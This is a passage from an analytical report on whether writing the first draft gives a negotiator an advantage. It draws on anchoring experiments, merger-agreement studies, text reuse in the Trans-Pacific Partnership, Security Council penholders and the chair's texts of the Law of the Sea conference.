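The same group published three more experiments in 2016, and Petrowsky and colleagues list their results. In the third, the opener gained when the offer revealed nothing (g = 0.90) and lost when it was informative (g = −1.24). In the second, an informative opening hurt the opener when the recipient was self-interested (g = −0.70) but not when the recipient was cooperative (g = 1.47). Each figure comes from a sample of about 20, so the sizes of these effects are very uncertain. But the pattern makes sense, because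 revealing information hurts the opener only if the recipient exploits it.

The recruiter's bluff could also work on a treaty draft. If A's draft includes joint research on the fish stock and B wants that research too, B can call it a burden and ask for more tonnes in exchange. But governments often state their positions publicly before drafting starts, so a draft may reveal less new information than an opening offer in a laboratory experiment. Governments also negotiate with each other repeatedly, and a delegation caught bluffing may find it harder to convince the others of its next objection.

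Knowing less than the other side is another reason to let it open. Galinsky described to Columbia Business School an experiment in which the seller of a 1970 Ford Thunderbird would have been glad to get $300, while the buyer wanted the car for parts that would cost at least $2,000 to buy separately. *When your anchor sinks your boat* (2017) examines the disadvantage of opening in negotiations where one side knows more than the other. A coastal state that has not surveyed its own fish stock is in much the same position as the seller, and might do better to read its neighbor's draft before naming a quota.

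### From a price to a treaty text

The negotiations in the reviewed studies covered an average of 1.6 issues, and none covered more than eight. Of the 374 results, 366 came from vignettes, laboratory experiments and classroom exercises, and 77 of the 90 studies used participants from Western societies. Petrowsky and colleagues call for research on real political and climate negotiations. Anyone applying their results to a treaty has to reason from the differences between treaty talks and the sale of a plant.

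Instructions are probably a delegation's best protection, provided that the ministry chooses its figures before it sees the draft. Galinsky gives similar advice to negotiators who can't make the first offer. But many ministries presumably write their instructions as comments on the draft after it arrives, so officials have read the drafter's number before choosing their own. Their training may not help much, since according to *Winning a battle but losing the war*, researchers have found anchoring in real estate valuations and judicial verdicts as well as in negotiations.

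The first number proposed should have less influence when there are many parties. In a market, Galinsky answered a price of $10,000 for two rugs with an offer of $100, and eventually paid $1,500. Treaty talks may produce a dozen such counteroffers within a week, all shown in square brackets next to the original. A delegate who read the draft article with six possible ceilings for global warming had six anchors, and by then it may have mattered little which government had written the first.

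A first draft of a treaty could be more or less likely to cause an impasse than a first offer in a two-person negotiation. When only two people are negotiating, one angry participant can end the talks. A treaty can often go ahead without an offended state, unless the talks run by consensus or the others need that state. But a draft sent to 150 governments is also much more likely to offend at least one of them.

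Time is a less obvious difference. Delegations have months to study a draft, so they can collect their own evidence and consider what the drafter would do without a treaty. In *First offers as anchors*, that kind of thinking removed the advantage of making the first offer. The first draft of a treaty also tends to come late, after governments have made statements and sent in proposals. In *Good things come to those who wait*, late first offers led to more creative agreements than early ones because the parties had exchanged more information. Waiting didn't seem to hurt the party that made the first offer. For the first experiment, the review puts the first-mover effect at 0.77 for early offers and 0.95 for late ones, though from samples of only 36. A government that wants to write the first draft may therefore have little reason to produce it before the parties have talked.

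The experiments on first offers are of little help with most treaty text, which consists of words rather than numbers. Researchers measure anchoring by how far a counteroffer moves along a scale of dollars or points, and no such scale connects "shall cooperate" with "shall endeavor to cooperate", or two definitions of a fishing vessel. A delegate may leave the drafter's definition alone because it seems good enough or because nobody has time to write a better one, but these studies tested neither explanation.

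For the same reason, the experiments could understate what a drafter gains. A buyer who dislikes a price of $31 million can easily reply with $20 million, but changing an article takes a delegation far more work. Someone who thinks the drafter gains mainly because amending is laborious could accept that moving first on a price has no effect and still want to write the draft.

### Quotas, targets and thresholds

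The results should apply best to terms that resemble a price, meaning numbers that the parties want to move in opposite directions and that no rule or precedent has already settled. Examples include fishing quotas, emissions targets, financial contributions, the number of inspections a year, and thresholds such as the size above which a factory has to report its emissions. The number of ratifications needed before a treaty takes effect is also a threshold, but precedent usually narrows the choice.

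An experiment by Gunia and colleagues provides a small piece of evidence for this. Participants negotiated eight issues of different kinds. According to the figures in the review, the first mover's advantage was 0.60 on issues where interests were simply opposed, 0.19 on those that allowed trade-offs, and 0.13 on those where both sides wanted the same thing. Each estimate is based on about 40 cases, so the differences may be partly due to chance.

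However, a number in a draft may not anchor negotiators just because it resembles a price. In the merger agreements Badawi and de Fontenay studied, the drafter did no better on the large fees, which were the most price-like terms. The companies presumably arrive with their own figures. Ministers, too, may have debated a national emissions target for months before any draft appears. If preparation protects against anchoring, the numbers most open to it would be minor ones on which delegations have no instructions, such as the deadline for answering a request or the interval between reports.

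This is a guess, but researchers could test it without persuading any government to take part. *The Impact of a Biased Starting Position* (1995), by Korhonen, Oretskin and colleagues, already provides part of the design. It describes experiments in Helsinki and New Mexico on whether a biased starting text affects the outcome when two parties negotiate from a single text. A version for treaties could have groups of six or more teams negotiate from a draft of 30 articles. The draft would allow 30 days to answer a request for information in half of the groups and 90 days in the other half. If the two halves agreed on different deadlines but similar quotas, preparation would be a likely reason.

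## Whether surviving wording shows the drafter's influence

Researchers who study real agreements usually have to work backwards from the signed text. Counting the words that survived is easier than testing whether the drafter got better terms, which requires finding out who drafted the text and deciding which terms are better for each side. Badawi and de Fontenay probably came closest to such a test in their study of American mergers, where public records usually show whose lawyers wrote the first draft.

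### What drafters of merger agreements gain

Before shareholders vote on a merger, a listed company normally sends them an account of how it was negotiated. Badawi and de Fontenay used these accounts to identify the first drafter in 842 deals signed between 2007 and 2016. Buyers and sellers had each drafted almost exactly half. The researchers then compared four terms, all of which concern what happens if a deal falls through between signing and completion:

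- The termination fee is what the seller pays the buyer if it backs out, for example to accept a better offer. It is usually 2 to 4% of the deal's value.
- The reverse termination fee is what the buyer pays the seller if it can't complete the purchase, for example because it failed to raise the money.
- The go-shop period is a number of days after signing in which the seller may look for a higher offer. Most agreements don't include one.
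- The material-adverse-change clause lets the buyer walk away without paying anything if the seller's business deteriorates badly before completion. It typically runs to between 300 and 800 words, much of it a list of exceptions that protect the seller. The researchers scored each clause on an index, with higher scores for clauses that favor the seller.

They analysed auctions separately because sellers draft in 90% of auctions but only 21% of other deals. For each of the other deals, they estimated the chance that the seller would draft. They based the estimate on the deal's value, the seller's industry, the form of payment, the governing law, whether the buyer was an investment fund, and the premium over the seller's earlier share price. The premium was a rough measure of bargaining power, because a seller in a strong position should get a higher price.

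They then matched each seller-drafted deal with two buyer-drafted deals that had a similar estimated chance of being drafted by the seller, which gave a sample of 88 seller-drafted and 176 buyer-drafted deals. If two deals each had an estimated chance of 25% but the seller drafted only one, the recorded features don't explain why. A difference in their terms is therefore more likely to come from the draft than it would be in two unmatched deals.

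The table shows how the terms differed when the seller drafted, after further adjustment for year and industry. The intervals are calculated from the published standard errors. The last column divides each difference by the term's standard deviation among all non-auction deals.

| Term | Difference when the seller drafted (95% interval) | Gain to the seller, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
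| Termination fee, % of deal value | −0.17 (−0.43 to 0.10) | 0.14 |
| Reverse termination fee, % of deal value | +0.62 (−0.01 to 1.24) | 0.24 |
| Go-shop period, days | +3.6 (0.6 to 6.6) | 0.27 |
| Material-adverse-change index | +0.66 (0.05 to 1.27) | 0.26 |

Badawi and de Fontenay conclude that drafting first is associated with better terms on the go-shop period and the material-adverse-change clause, but they find little or no evidence of this for the two fees. Only 13% of non-auction deals had a go-shop period, and those periods averaged 37 days. The extra 3.6 days for sellers who drafted therefore probably means that more of them got a go-shop period at all, rather than that they got slightly longer ones.

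The auctions provide a weaker test because the matched sample included only 25 in which the buyer drafted. Fees again showed no clear difference. Sellers who drafted scored 0.77 points higher on the material-adverse-change clause, a slightly larger gap than outside auctions, but with so few deals the true difference could be zero.

### Whether the pattern tells against anchoring

Badawi and de Fontenay reason that if a first draft worked as an anchor, it should affect the two fees, which are numbers, at least as much as it affects the wording of the material-adverse-change clause. They found no significant effect on the fees, so they rule out anchoring.

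They also doubt that drafters did better because strong parties drafted more often, since drafters should then have done better on all four terms. They doubt that law firms' experience explains the result either, because the firms with the most experience of mergers were not noticeably more likely to write the first draft.

That leaves the drawbacks of negotiating. Both companies usually want to sign quickly, since a delay can attract a rival bidder or let the news leak. A client in a hurry fights over the fees, which it can value in dollars, and lets its lawyers accept much of the other side's wording elsewhere. The lawyers may also have their own reasons for contesting particular clauses, and the client can't easily check whether they chose well.

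The estimates support the point about negotiating costs better than the point about anchoring. Adjusting for year and industry barely changes the estimate for the reverse termination fee (0.618 before, 0.617 after). It stopped being statistically significant only because the margin of error grew slightly. On a $2 billion deal, it would be worth about $12 million to the seller. In standard deviations, it is nearly as large as the effect on the material-adverse-change clause. To show that drafting affects words more than numbers, a researcher has to show that the two effects differ, and these are very close.

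Another reason the termination fee is a poor test of anchoring is that the law may keep it within a narrow range, so that an extreme number in a draft can't move it far. Delaware law governs about 80% of the deals, and under it, directors may breach their duties if they agree to a fee high enough to deter other bidders.

Companies may also settle the fees in a short list of terms before drafting the full agreement. Badawi and de Fontenay reply that in auctions the parties negotiate only through the draft, and that drafters had no advantage on the fees there either. But with 25 buyer-drafted auctions, the estimate for the reverse fee ranges from −0.83 to 1.24 points, which includes the 0.62 found outside auctions.

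Separate evidence supports the idea that the time and effort of negotiating matter. *The Value of M&A Drafting* (Badawi, de Fontenay and Nyarko, 2023) examined 2,141 merger agreements and identified deals that seemed to have leaked shortly before their announcement, which puts lawyers under sudden time pressure. Lawyers on these deals changed their templates less than lawyers who had started from the same template without a leak. This shows that wording can survive because nobody had time to edit it, though it doesn't show who gained from the unchanged wording.

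### What matching cannot rule out

Matching can't correct for features nobody recorded, such as an urgent need for cash that leads a seller both to let the buyer draft and to accept a weak material-adverse-change clause. The four terms are also a small part of a long contract. A buyer might accept a high reverse fee in return for stricter promises about the state of the business, which would count as a loss for the buyer in a study of the fee alone. Badawi and de Fontenay acknowledge both problems and say they are therefore cautious in drawing conclusions.

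It is also unclear how much the drafter's advantage is worth. Delaware's main business court did not find a material adverse change in any merger case until 2018. But the clause can matter without a court ruling. After Yahoo disclosed large data breaches in 2016, Verizon got $350 million off the purchase price and in return agreed that the breaches would not count as a material adverse change. If the exact wording of the clause seldom affects such bargaining, lawyers are sensible to leave the other side's version alone, and the drafter's higher score on the index is worth very little.

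### How researchers measure text reuse

Researchers who study treaties rarely have anything like the merger index. Most instead measure text reuse, which is wording in one agreement that appears word for word in an earlier agreement or draft. A common method is to ignore punctuation and capitalization, use a computer to find every run of at least six words that appears in both texts, and divide the number of matching words by the length of one of the texts.

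Article 4 of the invented fishing treaty shows what this method can detect. It has 17 words: "Each Party shall limit its annual catch in the Strait to the tonnage given in Annex I." Suppose a later treaty contains one of these versions:

| Later wording | Matching words | Share of Article 4 reused |
|---|---|---|
| "Each Party shall limit its annual catch in the Strait to the tonnage set by the Commission." | 13 | 76% |
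| "Each Party shall endeavor to limit its annual catch in the Strait to the tonnage given in Annex I." | 14 | 82% |
| "No Party may take more fish from the Strait in a year than Annex I allows." | 0 | 0% |

The first version gives a commission control of the quotas, and the second weakens a duty to act into a duty to try, yet both score highly. The third keeps the original rule in different words and scores zero. A government could therefore keep most of its wording but lose the argument that mattered, or win that argument with none of its wording in the final text. Such errors may partly cancel out on long texts, but the most important changes in a treaty often involve only a few words.

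The percentage of shared wording also depends on which text's length it is divided by. If a 200,000-word treaty contains all of an earlier 10,000-word agreement, 100% of the agreement has survived, but it makes up only 5% of the treaty.

A drafter may also have copied wording from someone else. Badawi and de Fontenay note that merger lawyers may start from a contract that another firm wrote. Earlier research by Todd Allee and Manfred Elsig indicates that countries often use their past trade agreements as models for new ones. If country A copies a clause from a treaty that country C drafted 20 years earlier, and the clause survives, a researcher counting reused words could credit either country.

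### The Trans-Pacific Partnership

The Trans-Pacific Partnership was a trade agreement among twelve countries around the Pacific. President Obama defended it by arguing that it would let America write the rules of trade before China did. In *Who wrote the rules for the Trans-Pacific Partnership?*, Allee and Lugg (2016) tested whether America had written the agreement's rules. They compared the final text with 74 trade agreements that its members had signed since 1995, and calculated how much of each older agreement the final text repeated word for word.

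The table gives the average for each country's agreements and the year the country joined the process. It leaves out Brunei and Vietnam, which are not in the published list.

| Country | Joined | Average share of its earlier agreements that reappears |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2008 | 44.7% |
| Australia | 2008 | 33.1% |
| Peru | 2008 | 33.0% |
| Canada | 2012 | 32.7% |
| Chile | 2005 | 30.8% |
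| Singapore | 2005 | 28.3% |
| Malaysia | 2010 | 27.1% |
| New Zealand | 2005 | 25.9% |
| Japan | 2013 | 24.6% |
| Mexico | 2012 | 23.5% |

These percentages are shares of the old agreements, so the American figure does not mean that the United States wrote 44.7% of the new one. The ten figures add up to 304% because the same passage can appear in several countries' earlier agreements and count for each of them.

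The United States is nevertheless well ahead. The ten older agreements that overlapped most with the new text were all American, and about half the wording of the American agreements with Bahrain, Oman and South Korea reappeared in it. The United States still came first when Allee and Lugg used only recent agreements, left out agreements between members, or allowed small differences in wording.

The American share varied by subject. On average, 80% of the text of earlier American investment chapters reappeared, or more than 7,500 words. The figure was 68% for financial services, 32% for labor and 19% for rules against dumping (selling exports at unfairly low prices). The United States had the highest share in 11 of the 15 chapters compared and the second highest in the other four.

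The Americans may have got what they wanted on a subject even where the share is low. If they proposed a new rule on labor and everyone accepted it, the rule would not count because it would not be in any earlier agreement. A high share may also overstate their influence. Six of the other eleven members already had trade agreements with the United States, so their officials knew much of the American wording and their governments had accepted it before. Accepting it again may have been only a small concession.

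Allee and Lugg conclude that bargaining power largely decides whose model prevails. But their study, like the one of 493 trade agreements by Lugg, Lund and colleagues, covers only finished texts, so it can't separate the effect of market power from that of drafting first. American agreements resemble one another much more closely than most countries' do, which suggests that American negotiators arrive with a text almost ready and could easily have proposed it first.

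### What the 2005 agreement implies

New Zealand, Singapore, Chile and Brunei signed a trade agreement in 2005 that they meant other countries to join, and the United States began negotiating with them three years later. If the earliest text always prevailed, much of these four small economies' wording should have survived in the agreement that followed.

The wording of the 2005 agreement seems to have survived much less than the American wording. The three founders in the table rank fifth, sixth and eighth. Chile signed the 2005 agreement but appears among the fifteen closest matches only through its agreement with the United States, so the 2005 agreement can't be one of them. Allee and Lugg don't report a separate figure for it, so how much of it survived is unknown.

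This counts against a simple version of the drafting view, in which whoever writes first keeps the advantage even when stronger parties join later. It is weaker evidence against the version this report uses, because the 2005 agreement may not have been the first draft of the later one. If the larger group set the 2005 text aside and began from American proposals, the United States was the first drafter of the later agreement, though its power would still explain how it got the drafting restarted.

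Market size can't explain the whole ranking, however. Japan had the second-largest economy in the group but ranks ninth, far below Peru. Allee and Lugg suggest that Japan and Mexico may have scored low because they joined late, when much of the text presumably existed already. This would support the drafting view, since even a large economy finds it hard to reopen agreed wording. But Canada joined in the same year as Mexico and scored nine points higher. Canada's own agreements may already have been more like the American ones.

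To learn more, a researcher would need the dated texts that each delegation proposed for each chapter. The most useful chapters would be those where a small country proposed the first text and the United States preferred a different one.

### Penholders in the Security Council

The UN Security Council is a better place to look for the drafter's influence, because it passes dozens of resolutions a year and diplomats generally know who drafted them. Its five permanent members (the United States, Britain, France, China and Russia) can veto a resolution, and ten other members serve two-year terms. On most subjects one member, called the penholder, drafts the Council's texts and leads the talks on them.

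According to *The Security Council and the Power of the Pen* (2026), a study by the research group Security Council Report, the United States, Britain and France lead or jointly lead the drafting on 34 of the Council's 45 active subjects. This arrangement is fairly recent. In the early 1990s the Council's president usually led the negotiations, with all the members present.

A penholder who wants to renew a peacekeeping mission usually shows a draft to the other permanent members first. On African subjects, the three African members now often see it early too. The draft then goes to all fifteen members, who discuss it in one or more meetings and comment on revised versions by email. The process typically takes two or three weeks. The penholder largely controls the timetable, and Security Council Report says that some see a longer timetable as a disadvantage because it gives other members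 time to raise difficult issues.

Mandates also expire, so members are in much the same position as the voters in Romer and Rosenthal's model. If members reject the draft, the mission may have to close. Their main protection is a short extension on the old terms, such as the three months the Council gave its Afghanistan mission in March 2026.

The most direct evidence on whether penholders gain comes from the political scientist Andrea Knapp, who has interviewed 75 diplomats and compiled data on 2,179 draft resolutions. In *Written evidence submitted by Andrea Knapp (UKU0001)*, she told a British parliamentary inquiry in March 2025 that drafters' policy preferences frequently end up in the final resolution, even though the other members negotiate the text afterwards. This finding came from a statistical study she had not yet published. Several diplomats also told her that states not involved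 in the drafting had almost no chance of changing British texts later.

This finding concerns what drafters want, so it is more direct evidence of a first-draft advantage than a count of surviving words. But drafters are again not a random group. Knapp reports that Britain gives up the lead only when it has no direct interest in a subject or when rivalry among the permanent members threatens to block any decision. Britain therefore drafts on the subjects it cares about most, where it would also fight hardest if another state were drafting. Elected members told her that Britain pressured their governments at home to vote for its drafts. On Myanmar, where Britain leads, it has avoided proposing texts that go against China's interests, so some of its success may come from anticipating what China would accept.

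Choosing co-authors creates a similar problem. Knapp (2025), in *Twin diplomacy*, finds that states tend to work with partners like themselves, so two co-authors may both like the result because they agreed before they started writing.

Helou and Hosli (2026) studied who sponsored draft resolutions from 2009 to 2023 and concluded that the United States, Britain and France remain prominent largely because they can draft texts and lead negotiations. Elected members also have influence, mainly by co-sponsoring texts and forming coalitions. But sponsorship shows only who publicly backed a text, not who got better terms.

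### When the pen and the veto are in different hands

A few cases allow a rough comparison because the drafter lacked a veto or faced someone who had one. In March 2024 the Security Council adopted its first resolution demanding a ceasefire in Gaza, which the ten elected members had drafted jointly. They later wrote three more drafts on Gaza, and each won 14 of the 15 votes but was vetoed by the United States. Controlling the text did not help the elected members when a permanent member preferred no resolution.

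A veto also limits what a permanent member can get from its own draft. In 2011 the United States wrote a text to renew the UN force that monitors the ceasefire between Israel and Syria, and included long passages on the political situation in Syria. Russia circulated a rival draft with only the usual technical language. According to Security Council Report, the members merged the two, keeping references to events in the area where the force operated but leaving out the demonstrations against the Syrian government. The two countries have written these renewals together ever since, to avoid another contest between drafts.

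The choice of drafter can also affect whether the Council agrees at all. From 2019 it failed to adopt a statement on the UN office for Central Africa, largely because members disagreed about references to climate change. In 2024 Britain shared the drafting with Mozambique. This gave Britain less control over the text but reportedly helped to win Russian support, and the Council adopted a statement.

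A count of reused words would not clearly show any of this, and it would also miss what a drafter leaves out. In February 2025 the United States alone drafted a resolution that called for a swift end to the war in Ukraine but did not mention Russia's full-scale invasion or reaffirm Ukraine's territorial integrity. The Security Council adopted the text with ten votes, while its five European members abstained in protest. The omission was probably the most important thing about the American draft.

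States can also influence a text without drafting it. According to Security Council Report, the Council's three African members sometimes prefer to advise the penholder privately, because sharing that role would oblige them to balance everyone's interests and weaken their own demands. If the penholder takes their advice, the wording will look like the penholder's.

### Separating the pen from the power

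When a strong state nearly always drafts, an observer cannot isolate the effect of drafting. Suppose A is stronger than B and they are dividing a catch of 100 tonnes. A gets 64 tonnes if it drafts and 60 if B drafts. Drafting therefore gains A 4 tonnes, and most of its success comes from its strength. But if A drafts every time, the observer sees only that the drafter gets 64 tonnes and the other state gets 36, and may attribute the whole 28-tonne gap to drafting. The observer needs some cases in which B drafts for reasons unrelated to its strength.

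The presidency of the UN Security Council rotates monthly among its members in alphabetical order. Finke argues in *Conditional Agenda-Setting in the UN Security Council* that the term is so short that the president can influence only urgent resolutions. For those, which member is in charge depends on when the crisis occurs. Something similar happened in February 2025, when China and Pakistan circulated a draft on the Afghanistan mission and the United States and South Korea circulated another the next day. The members let China lead the talks and merge the drafts because it held the presidency that month. Such cases are rare because penholders now do most of the drafting.

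The pen rotates more regularly on West Africa and the Sahel. Since 2018, one West African and one Western European elected member have shared it. Their terms overlap, so usually only one changes at a time. Niger and Belgium held it in 2020, Niger and Ireland in 2021, and Ghana and Ireland in 2022. A researcher could record each country's aims before it took over and check whether the Council's texts moved towards them afterwards. The researcher would have to interpret the results carefully, because half of the other elected members also change each January and events in the region change too. The results would also provide little evidence about strong states, because none takes part in the rotation.

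Model treaties could help rule out the size of the drafter's market as the reason a clause was adopted. An international organization has no market, so market size can't be why states copy a clause from its model. But the states may copy the clause only because it suits the stronger of them.

The cleanest study would choose the first drafter of each article by lot. Before talks began and lots were drawn, each delegation would privately score the possible outcomes for every article. Researchers would then compare each delegation's scores for the final terms of the articles it drafted with its scores for the rest. Drawing lots would keep a delegation's power from affecting which articles it drafted, and the scores would measure how much it valued the terms rather than whether its wording survived. Repeating the study with strong and weak delegations would show whether drafting first helps one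 more than the other.

If the real effect were about 0.26 standard deviations, as it was for the material-adverse-change clause, researchers would need roughly 230 articles in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That is about a dozen treaties with 40 articles each. They would probably need more, because delegations trade one article against another, so the results within a treaty are not independent.

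Governments are very unlikely to let a lottery decide who drafts an article on weapons inspections, but they might accept one for reporting forms, definitions and technical annexes. If the merger results carry over to treaties, these are also the provisions where a drafter is most likely to gain something.

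## Whether a chair's text removes the advantage

Governments often give the job of drafting a whole treaty to a presiding officer, who writes the draft, called a chair's text, on his or her own responsibility. Supporters of the single negotiating text expect a chair's text to remove the first-draft advantage, because no government writes the draft.

The Third UN Conference on the Law of the Sea is a good case for checking whether a chair's text removes the advantage of writing the first draft. About 150 states negotiated there between 1973 and 1982, mostly from texts that the chairs had written, and anyone can compare those texts with the final convention.

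### How the chairs came to draft

The conference divided its work among three committees, all open to every state. The First Committee dealt with mining the seabed beyond national limits. The Second covered most of the older subjects, including territorial waters, straits and fishing, and the Third covered pollution and scientific research.

Delegates had no agreed draft to start from. At the first substantive session, in Caracas in 1974, the Second Committee sorted many proposals into papers that listed the main alternatives on each issue. Stevenson and Oxman (1975), who had both represented the United States at the conference, report in *The Third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea* that delegates then put off the hard choices because they were sure there would be another session.

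The rules also made it hard to force a choice. Governments had made a "gentleman's agreement" not to vote on matters of substance until they had exhausted all efforts at consensus. After that, a provision needed the support of two thirds of the states voting, and those in favor had to be a majority of the states taking part in the session. With 140 states taking part, a vote of 60 to 20 would have failed because a majority required 71.

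The next session, in Geneva in 1975, was deadlocked for six weeks, according to Lake's *Report on the Third Session of the U.N. Conference on the Law*. The conference's president, Hamilton Shirley Amerasinghe of Sri Lanka, suggested negotiating in regional groups, but the delegates refused. He then proposed that the chairman of each committee write a single text. The conference agreed on 18 April, and the chairmen had their texts ready by 7 May, too late for anyone to debate them before going home. Lake adds that delegations were far from convinced that the chairmen were the best people to write the texts.

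The chairmen started from existing drafts. In a second article under the same title, on the Geneva session, Stevenson and Oxman list the drafts that went into the Second Committee's text. Legal experts from some 40 countries had met daily under Jens Evensen of Norway to write articles on a 200-mile economic zone. Britain and Fiji had led a group that wrote articles on straits. The Group of 77, by then over 100 developing countries, also had articles on the zone. Its chairman, Kedadi (1975), sent these to the Second Committee's chairman on 1 May, six days before the text was due. He admitted that the group had not finished discussing them but hoped they might be "of some assistance".

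Governments helped draft the 1975 text by competing to supply the chairmen with wording. Those with a finished draft at the right moment probably had the best chance of seeing it used.

Christopher Pinto of Sri Lanka, who led the First Committee's working group, had been looking for a compromise between developing and industrial countries on the seabed text. *The Third United Nations Law of the Sea Conference* (1976), a report by private citizens who advised the American government, says that the committee's chairman, Paul Engo of Cameroon, extensively rewrote Pinto's draft and moved it towards the Group of 77's positions. In Stevenson and Oxman's less pointed account, Pinto's first draft already reflected mostly developing countries' positions, and his revised version, based on private consultations, missed the deadline.

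Both versions circulated, so it is possible to compare what two chairs wrote on the same subject within a few weeks. The treaty would create an international Authority to manage the seabed, with a Council to take many of the decisions:

| | Engo's text | Pinto's revised text |
|---|---|---|
| Council seats for countries with a large stake in mining | 6 | 9 |
| Majority for important decisions | Two thirds plus one | Three quarters |
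| Votes needed to block a decision, in a Council of 36 with all voting | 12 | 10 |
| Allies these countries would need | 6 | 1 |

The last two rows assume that Pinto also wanted a Council of 36. If so, the industrial countries would have had nearly enough votes to block decisions by themselves under his text, but only half the votes they needed under Engo's. Both men were officers of the conference, and neither represented a country with a mining industry to protect. The choice between two chairs could therefore matter as much as the choice between two governments.

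### A basis for negotiation only

Amerasinghe answered this worry by denying that the texts had any status. In a note opening the United Nations' *Informal Single Negotiating Text* (1975), he called it "a procedural device" that was neither a negotiated text nor an accepted compromise. Earlier proposals kept their standing, and delegations could still submit new ones. He used much the same words a year later in the United Nations' *Revised single negotiating text*.

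According to the United Nations' *Memorandum by the President of the Conference on document A/CONF.62/WP.10* (1977), the disclaimer was meant to keep the chairmen's texts from having the status of a basic proposal, which stands unless the required majority rejects it. Articles by the UN's International Law Commission had that status when delegates worked from them at an earlier conference on the law of the sea, in 1958.

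In the invented fishing treaty, suppose the chair's text gives state A 60,000 tonnes. If the text is a basic proposal, state B needs a large majority to remove that figure. If it is only a basis for negotiation, B can propose 40,000 as an alternative with equal formal status. Formally, then, the disclaimer removes most of the advantage a drafter could gain from the difficulty of amending the text.

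In practice, delegates soon gave the texts more weight than this. In their 1976 report, the advisers observed that first drafts "tend to take on a life of their own" and carry "almost a presumption of agreement" unless someone objects strongly. They expected large changes to get harder the longer the same text remained under negotiation. One of the advisers was Louis Sohn, whom Fisher and Ury credited with the idea of the one-text procedure.

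Some governments adopted the presumption voluntarily, two years before the conference adopted any rule on the subject. The Asian-African Legal Consultative Committee's *Study on the Revised Single Negotiating Texts* (1976) describes a meeting of its members in New Delhi that February. They agreed to work mainly from the chairmen's texts, to propose only changes that others were likely to accept, and not to simply restate their national positions.

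### The revisions of 1976 and 1977

The chairmen revised their texts in the spring of 1976. According to the Asian-African Legal Consultative Committee, the new seabed part contained basic changes, while the Second and Third Committees' parts had no substantial ones. *Report by Mr. Andres Aguilar M., Chairman of the Second Committee* notes that the Second Committee held only informal meetings in its next round of talks, later that year, so there are no records of them.

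In June 1977 the conference asked Amerasinghe and the three chairmen to combine everything into one composite text. Amerasinghe could make suggestions, but each chairman had the last word on his own committee's subjects. Where delegates had not negotiated an issue, the chairmen had to leave the existing wording alone, apart from consequential changes. This rule favored whatever wording the 1975 texts contained. For example, Engo's first text put the seabed Authority in Jamaica because the Group of 77 had wanted it there. Malta and Fiji later offered to be hosts, but the conference had not discussed the matter by 1977, so Jamaica stayed in the text. The Authority is now based in Kingston, although the Group of 77's support may have mattered more than the early drafting.

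The seabed part caused a serious quarrel. Evensen had led several weeks of talks on the mining system and produced compromise articles that the industrial countries thought they could work with. Engo changed them after the negotiations ended. The president's memorandum lists his main additions:

- Contracts with states and companies had to enable the Authority to carry out its own functions, with specific mention of technology and finance.
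- Several articles strengthened the transfer of mining technology to the Authority.
- A new paragraph provided for what would happen if a later review conference could not agree on a permanent system.

According to the memorandum, Engo's reasons were that the temporary system might otherwise favor contractors over the Authority and that the review clause had met with "considerable scepticism". Elliot Richardson, who led the American delegation, objected to the contents and to the private way Engo had prepared them. He said the United States would have to reconsider whether the negotiations were worth continuing.

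Amerasinghe distanced himself from the text, writing that each chairman bore full responsibility for his own part. He added that this was "not an enunciation of a new doctrine of collective irresponsibility".

The Second Committee's chairman had also used his discretion in 1977, with much less trouble. The 1975 text had defined the high seas as the waters outside the economic zone and other national waters, and maritime countries feared losing their traditional freedoms inside the zone. In the last days of the session, a group of the most interested delegations wrote new articles. The chairman put them in the composite text although, according to the memorandum, they were "by no means a negotiated solution". Delegates accepted them as a basis for further talks, probably because the delegations that cared most had written them, whereas Engo had made his changes on his own.

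### The 1978 rule

When the conference next met, it changed the procedure for revising the text. The United Nations' *Reports of the Committees and Negotiating Groups* (1978) contain both the draft of the new rule and the version that delegates adopted on 13 April. Under the rule, changes to the composite text should "emerge from the negotiations themselves", and neither the president nor a chairman should introduce one alone unless the full conference found that it offered a substantially improved prospect of consensus.

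The draft had required the change to be acceptable to "an overwhelming majority", but the adopted version refers to "widespread and substantial support". Delegates may have preferred the new wording because it does not suggest counting votes. The conference also made the president and chairmen jointly responsible for revisions, so Engo could no longer decide alone.

Read strictly, the test of support could apply only to changes that one person introduces. But under the timetable, the results of all negotiations went to the full conference before any revision. A delegation that wanted different wording therefore had to show broad support for it there, while one that liked the existing wording only had to show that such support was missing.

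Suppose 150 delegations are choosing between two versions of an article. Ninety prefer version Y, sixty prefer version X, and both groups feel strongly. If the chair's text contains X, sixty objections are enough to show that Y lacks widespread support, and X stays. If the text contains Y, the sixty can't replace it with X. The result depends on what the chair wrote, even though the delegations' preferences are the same in both cases. In a simple majority vote, Y would win either way.

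The final vote limits this. If the sixty dislike Y enough to vote against the entire convention, the remaining ninety are only 60% of the total, short of two thirds. A chair can therefore decide an article if the losers would still accept the package, but can't safely do so if a large group would reject the package over it. The agenda setter in Romer and Rosenthal's model faces the same limit.

In the seabed dispute, the rule stopped Engo from making further changes by himself, but it left his 1977 text in place as the version others had to replace. The Americans had wanted to restrain the chair, but they ended up with the burden of changing his text.

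The conference reduced that burden by dividing the subject among negotiating groups. Oxman (1979), in *The Third United Nations Conference on the Law of The Sea*, lists seven groups and their chairmen. Of the three groups that covered the seabed, Frank Njenga of Kenya chaired the one on the mining system, Tommy Koh of Singapore chaired the one on finance, and Engo kept only the one on the organs of the Authority.

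The United Nations (1979) published the first revision of the composite text on 28 April 1979. Two more followed in 1980, and in 1981 the text became an official draft convention. According to United Nations records, Amerasinghe insisted in 1979 that any delegation could reserve its position on one provision until it was satisfied on others. He considered this the only reasonable meaning of a package deal. This right made late changes risky, because reopening one article could release other delegations from their side of a bargain.

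By April 1982, delegates had very little room left to change the text. According to United Nations records, an East German delegate told the conference that the fate of most late amendments showed the great majority "was not prepared to permit substantive changes". The conference adopted the convention on 30 April by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions, and opened it for signature at Montego Bay, Jamaica, on 10 December.

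### The 200-mile economic zone

In its economic zone, a coastal state controls fishing, oil and other resources, while foreign ships and aircraft may pass freely. The main terms hardly changed between the first text and the last:

| Subject | 1975 text | 1982 convention |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum width | 200 nautical miles | 200 nautical miles |
| Natural resources | "Sovereign rights" for the coastal state | "Sovereign rights" for the coastal state |
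| Scientific research | "Exclusive jurisdiction" for the coastal state | "Jurisdiction", as other articles provide |
| Fishing by landlocked neighbors | An equitable share in the living resources | An equitable share in an appropriate part of the surplus |
| Conflicts over rights the treaty does not assign | Settle on the basis of equity | Settle on the basis of equity |

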